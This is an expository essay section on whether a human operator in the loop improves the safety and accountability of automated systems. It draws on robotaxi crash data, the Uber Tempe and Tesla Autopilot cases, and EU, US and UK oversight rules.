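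Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. At that rate, the expected number for Waymo was 1.1, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo says that even its current mileage is not enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries. A fall in deaths is likely, given the large fall in serious injuries.

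All these figures describe average safety. So few of the total miles are driven during power cuts or earthquakes that even very poor behaviour in one would barely change the average. Crash rates also leave out harm done without a collision, such as the delay to an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

A robotaxi that does not understand a situation can usually pull over and wait, so it needs less human improvisation than an airliner, which has to keep flying until someone finds a place to land. Because of this difference, the success of robotaxis is only weak evidence for removing airline pilots. The same applies to using the landing on the Hudson to argue for putting drivers back into robotaxis.

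The comparison is also between a mostly automatic system, with remote assistance available, and people driving alone. It shows that the system does better than the average driver in these cities, but not whether a good driver on board would make the robotaxi safer by correcting its mistakes or less safe by overriding its correct actions.

### Counting saves and accidents fairly

Accident statistics leave out most of what people do well. Holbrook and colleagues compare this to a problem the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Engineers wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Aviation investigators likewise study the few flights that end badly. A crew that prevents an accident usually leaves no report, and even the Hudson landing, which everyone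 survived, is recorded as an accident.

Holbrook and colleagues criticize plans based on the idea that full autonomy must be safest because pilots make errors. Up to 80 per cent of accidents involve human error, but that figure doesn't count the accidents the same people prevented. The objection is sound, though it doesn't show that they prevented many.

A count of saves has the opposite fault, because people sometimes create the danger they escape. The FAA report gives the example of unstabilized approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway at the wrong speed, height or rate of descent. Crews landed within all the normal limits after 87 per cent of these approaches, landed outside some limit after 10 per cent, and broke off the landing in only 3 per cent. An analyst could record most of the landings either as skilful recoveries or as risks that the crew should not have taken.

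In the terms of the break-even rule, accident records contain the failures that nobody rescued, *f*(1 − *r*), mixed with the machine's correct actions that a person spoiled, (1 − *f*)*w*. Accounts of saves cover only the failures that a person rescued, *f*·*r*. A fair comparison needs all three quantities from the same plant in the same conditions, and a measure of how severe each outcome was or would have been.

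Researchers could better measure what people add by recording a random sample of ordinary operations and using a simulator to estimate what the machine would have done without each human intervention. Waymo did part of this in a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona by an early version of its software, nearly all with a trained driver at the wheel. The cars were in 18 collisions or minor contacts, and simulations predicted another 29 if the drivers had not taken over when they did. A complete account would also include any contacts that needless takeovers caused.

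Aircraft already record much of the necessary data. Holbrook and colleagues found flights in which a pilot had slowed the descent early and so avoided going too fast at 1,000 feet. But the recordings don't show why a pilot acted. In a study of more than 10 million flights, only 12.4 per cent fully followed the published height and route for their arrival. The deviations may have included both errors and sensible attempts to avoid storms, so Holbrook and colleagues recommend combining flight data with interviews and trained observers.

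Simulation can reproduce only failures that somebody foresaw, so it is least reliable for the unforeseen failures at the centre of the robustness argument. Evidence about those has to come from real operations, where it accumulates slowly. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident in 10 million flights, the effect of a single safety measure can take six years to appear in the statistics.

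## Whether a person in the loop supplies accountability

Even a machine that crashes far less often than people do will sometimes kill someone. Somebody will have to answer for that death, and defenders of human control often say that only a person can. If they are right, accountability could justify keeping an operator who makes the system slower or even slightly less safe. The argument depends on what the operator is supposed to answer for, and on whether they had enough control to be fairly held responsible for it.

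### Blame, explanation and compensation

People use "accountability" to mean at least three things: having someone to blame, someone who can explain and correct a failure, and someone who pays for the harm.

Suppose a driverless taxi injures a cyclist because its software misjudged the cyclist's path. An insurer or the company can compensate the cyclist without anyone in the car, as long as it has the money and a legal duty to pay. Explaining the error requires the car's recordings and engineers who can interpret them. A person on board could describe what happened on the road, but probably not why the software made the error. That person could also correct only the one car, while the company can correct the whole fleet.

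Blame is most closely tied to the operator, but a person in the loop supplies someone to blame only where that person could have changed the outcome. If an operator had five seconds to brake before an injury and was looking at a phone, it may be fair to blame them, because an attentive person could have prevented it. It would be unfair to blame an operator who had only half a second.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility: blame, the duty to explain oneself to other people, the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens, and active responsibility, which means accepting beforehand that it is one's job to prevent harm. Active responsibility gives the best reason to want an operator present, because someone who expects to answer for a crash has a motive to watch the road, though even highly motivated supervisors miss faults.

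### The responsibility gap

The philosophical case for keeping people in control starts with the question of who is responsible for machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that we traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can predict what it will do. If its behaviour depends on what it has learned, neither may be able to predict it, and it would then be unjust to blame them.

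An insulin pump that keeps adjusting its own dosing rules would be an example. The manufacturer sells a program that passed every test, but a month of one patient's data changes it, and one night it delivers too much insulin. No engineer chose that dose, and the patient was asleep. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he calls unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

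The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon chooses to attack people who are surrendering, he argued, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who did not make that choice, or the officer who sent the weapon but could not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so it would be wrong to use such a weapon at all.

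The weak point in both arguments is the step from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody is responsible". A company may know that its cars will injure someone about once in a million miles without knowing where or when. It still chose to put the cars on the road at that level of risk, and we can judge that choice. On this view, many people share responsibility for what a learned controller does, including its programmers, its testers and the managers who released it. The difficulty is dividing the responsibility among them.

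Matthias and Sparrow could reply that blame for taking a risk is different from blame for a death. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the death. This is true, but the same can happen without learning machines, for example when a well-maintained tyre bursts. Societies usually tolerate an accident without a culprit if someone compensates the victims and someone investigates. War may be different, since the deaths are intended and an insurance payment would hardly be enough.

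The argument also gives only limited support to human-in-the-loop control. An operator closes the gap only if they can foresee what the machine is about to do and stop it. Someone who can do neither is no more responsible than the sleeping patient. The gap is also narrower for controllers that stop learning before they go into service, such as MonoRace's network, because engineers test the same version that flies.

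### What makes human control meaningful

Campaigners against autonomous weapons responded to the accountability gap by demanding "meaningful human control". The phrase attracted wide support partly because nobody had defined it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it in a way that engineers could design for.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject presence in the loop as the test of control. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks the information and options needed to control anything important. Someone can also play a real part in what happens without understanding what the system can do, or without being able to respond in the circumstances. In place of presence, they propose two necessary conditions.

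The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The people behind a driverless bus want it to keep to its timetable, but not if a passenger is having a heart attack. A bus that continued along its route because its software could not represent the emergency would fail to track their reasons, even if it drove perfectly.

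The tracing condition requires that people can always trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That human must also be able to understand what the system can do and to recognize that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to work inside the control loop. A driverless bus could satisfy both if it responds to the right things and an identifiable engineer understood its limits when approving it. A bus with a supervisor could still fail both if its software ignores medical emergencies and the supervisor does not know what it can detect. On this account, accountability therefore does not require the delay that a human decision adds to the loop.

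The conditions are hard to test, however. Nobody has a measure of how well a controller tracks moral reasons, and people disagree about which reasons are relevant. A company could also appear to satisfy the tracing condition by having an executive sign a form. Hundreds of people may build a modern controller, and possibly none of them understands all of it. In that case, the executive could be blamed for a system that they did not control.

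Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts can often order compensation based on a fairly simple causal link, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that makes operators criminally responsible without giving them real control may be treating them unfairly, and courts may not convict them.

### Operators who absorb the blame

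Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its operator can end up taking the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it. The title refers to a car's crumple zones, which collapse in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.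 A presidential commission found systemic problems, including the design of the control room, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

The commission was right that the operators made the accident worse. But someone else had chosen what the control room would display, and plant managers had known for weeks about the filter problem that started the accident. Elish objects to accounts that use "human error" to mean only the operator's errors and not those of designers and managers.

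Certification can build this bias into a system. Elish describes how an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover then goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

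Elish doesn't think operators are blamed every time an automated system fails. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Its operators saw a message saying the machine had not delivered the dose, so they could not have known otherwise. The press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. By the time the overdoses became widely known, months of inquiries had identified the cause. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident is public immediately and when they could have prevented it by acting differently.

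A few accidents chosen to illustrate an idea can't show how common the pattern is, but experiments give it some support. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes of cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more than the machine. They were giving first impressions of short descriptions, and investigators with months to study a crash may judge differently. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though one can influence the other.

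Supporters of meaningful human control can accept nearly all of this. They too reject the idea that someone is in control just by being present, and would say that the Three Mile Island operators lacked meaningful control. They can also argue that the crumple zone is a reason to give operators better information and more time, which would have helped at Three Mile Island but is much harder to do in a car that may need the driver to take over within two seconds.

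### Rules that require impossible oversight

Governments often respond to worries about automation by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies promise a safeguard that does not work, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The policies also shift blame from the agency and the software company to the front-line worker who failed to catch the error.

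Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would shift the burden of proof to agencies that want to use algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

The policies concern government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, not control tasks. The first flaw probably applies even more strongly to control, where a supervisor may have seconds to respond instead of days. Whether the second applies is less certain, because aircraft and medical devices must also pass technical tests. But the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a human safeguard that mostly failed.

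A defender of oversight rules could reply that an imperfect check is better than none, and that a government that drops the rules may never create the institutions Green wants instead. But the break-even rule for supervisors implies that an imperfect check can be worse than none. Green's proposal would require agencies to find out whether a supervisor is better than none before they rely on one, and the same requirement could apply to a carmaker.

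### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not work out that she was crossing the car's path. It also made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognized an emergency about 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid needless hard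 braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Police concluded from phone records that she had been streaming a television show, and that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

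The three kinds of accountability came from different places:

| What people wanted | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Someone to blame | Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. |
| Explanation and correction | The NTSB used the car's data to explain the crash. Uber removed the one-second wait, kept the Volvo's braking system on and put a second person back in its test cars. |
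| Compensation | Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. |

The person in the loop supplied only the blame. She couldn't have explained the software's mistakes, and the company paid the family.

Tempe is nevertheless a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than Three Mile Island. Elish, writing before the case ended, reasonably questioned whether people can do a safety driver's job. But Vasquez, unlike the nuclear operators, had the information she needed through the windscreen and several seconds to use it. It was fair to give her some of the blame, but it is harder to defend prosecuting her alone, since Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention as its main protection against software it knew was unfinished.

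### One-third of the fault in Florida

A Florida jury divided the blame differently in a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

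McGee also had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. He was still out of the loop by the definitions that Merat and colleagues proposed, because he was not monitoring the road. Tesla argued that driver error caused the crash, as CBT News reported in *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and allowed drivers to use it on roads it was not designed for.

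In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's third of total losses of about $129 million. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish, make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

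Placing most of the fault on the person in the loop can also reduce the compensation that victims receive. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla did not have to pay the 67 per cent that the jury assigned to McGee. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and few drivers could pay anything close to his $86 million share.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek reported in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business association, joined a brief that also objects to making carmakers liable for leaving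 out features that are not industry standard. The appeal was still pending in August.

If the verdict stands, it will give carmakers a financial reason to design for real drivers, including distracted ones. It does not establish a general rule, because the jury weighed the facts of one crash and another jury could divide the fault differently in a very similar case.

### What three sets of rules ask of the person

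Lawmakers can settle some of these questions before anyone is hurt. Three current regimes do so in very different ways.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Cars and aircraft fall mostly under their own safety laws. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

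These obligations do not apply yet because an amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. One reason for the delay is that companies are still waiting for technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures. Article 14 lists nearly everything that makes supervision difficult, but a formal ability to stop the system is of little use if the standards do not test whether supervisors use it in time.

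US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government explanation that "appropriate" is flexible, because no single level suits every situation. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The department also requires those who authorize or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

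Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for leaving the standard as ambiguous as in the original 2012 directive. Critics can fairly ask what level of judgement would be too low. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would write the standard into law and add a reference to "ultimate human responsibility". The bill would make the requirement harder for a future administration to drop but no more precise. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updated definitions, pointing out that people still do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

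Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a third approach. A company that wants to sell or run a self-driving vehicle must put itself forward as the body responsible for how the vehicle drives. While the vehicle drives itself, a person who may need to take over, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for things like insurance and must stay fit to drive. If the vehicle signals them to take over, they become responsible for the driving once a set period has passed. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the vehicle and nobody on board has any driving duties.

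Regulators can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw its permission to operate. Hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies. Senior managers can also be liable for it. Inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. Under an earlier law from 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

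| Rules | What a person must do while the system runs | Who mainly answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system, notice faults, and be able to override or stop it | The developer and the organization using the system |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise an "appropriate" level of judgement, possibly before the weapon is launched | Commanders and operators |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Take over when asked, or nothing if there is no user-in-charge | The authorized company or licensed operator |

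The British scheme provides explanation, correction and compensation without a person in the loop. It also assigns some blame, but less than the criminal law assigns to human drivers. A person who kills someone by driving dangerously can go to prison. If a self-driving car kills someone in the same way and its makers were honest with the regulator, probably nobody will. People who think justice requires an individual culprit will see this as a loss. Putting someone in the driver's seat would supply a culprit, but that person would be blamed without having driven the car.

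The Act also has one weak point at the handover, because a user who responds too slowly loses immunity when the handover period ends. Some drivers take far longer than average to respond. If regulators allow short periods, the user-in-charge could be blamed for failures they had little chance to prevent, an outcome the rest of the Act is designed to avoid.

### The price of accountability and who should set it

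Requiring a person in the loop for accountability can reduce both safety and speed. In the earlier break-even example, the supervisor of an excellent machine multiplied its errors by ten. A law requiring such a supervisor would provide someone to blame, but it would also cause those extra errors.

Requiring a person to approve each interception slows missile defence. Suppose a ship detects missiles 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, so that they will arrive in 80 seconds. If an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each interception, the ship can intercept at most eight missiles, however many interceptors it carries. The American directive allows for this. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks can skip a special review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need.

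Investigators depend on people who report their own mistakes and near misses, and people report less if a report may lead to prosecution. A system that is good at finding culprits may therefore be worse at explaining and correcting its failures. But without any threat of punishment, companies would have less reason to be careful. The British Act is meant to encourage both reporting and care by punishing dishonesty about safety while keeping its investigations free of blame.

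The operator and the company are both badly placed to decide how much safety or speed to give up for accountability. A company may keep a person in the loop to absorb liability, or remove them to save a salary, and neither motive has much to do with the public's interest. A jury sees one crash and its victims, but not the crashes that the same system prevented. The Chamber of Commerce objects to the Tesla verdict partly because it lets juries set design standards this way. The objection would be more persuasive if regulators had set a standard for supervising Autopilot that Tesla could point to.

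Legislatures and the regulators they appoint have the strongest claim to decide whether a human supervisor is required, because pedestrians and other road users bear the risk without having agreed to it. Green reaches a similar conclusion about government algorithms. Elected bodies can still choose badly, and may prefer a visible human safeguard to an effective one. Requiring them to publish evidence on which errors the supervisor corrects and which the supervisor introduces would make that harder.

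Some governments now state the principle much more broadly. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four proposed guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is used for good. Burnham also said elected governments must shape AI's future.

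Burnham was mainly concerned with advanced AI that could soon improve itself without human direction, not with cars or insulin pumps. Applied to control systems, the principle could mean that people set the limits, can detect failures and can withdraw a system that goes wrong, which a driverless vehicle can satisfy. But requiring a person to be ready to correct every action would conflict with Britain's plans for vehicles that carry nobody able to drive. Three of the four guardrails concern disclosure, independent checks and public benefit, which depend more on institutions than on an operator. International negotiators would have to define the first, the ability to step in, including how quickly someone must be able to do so.
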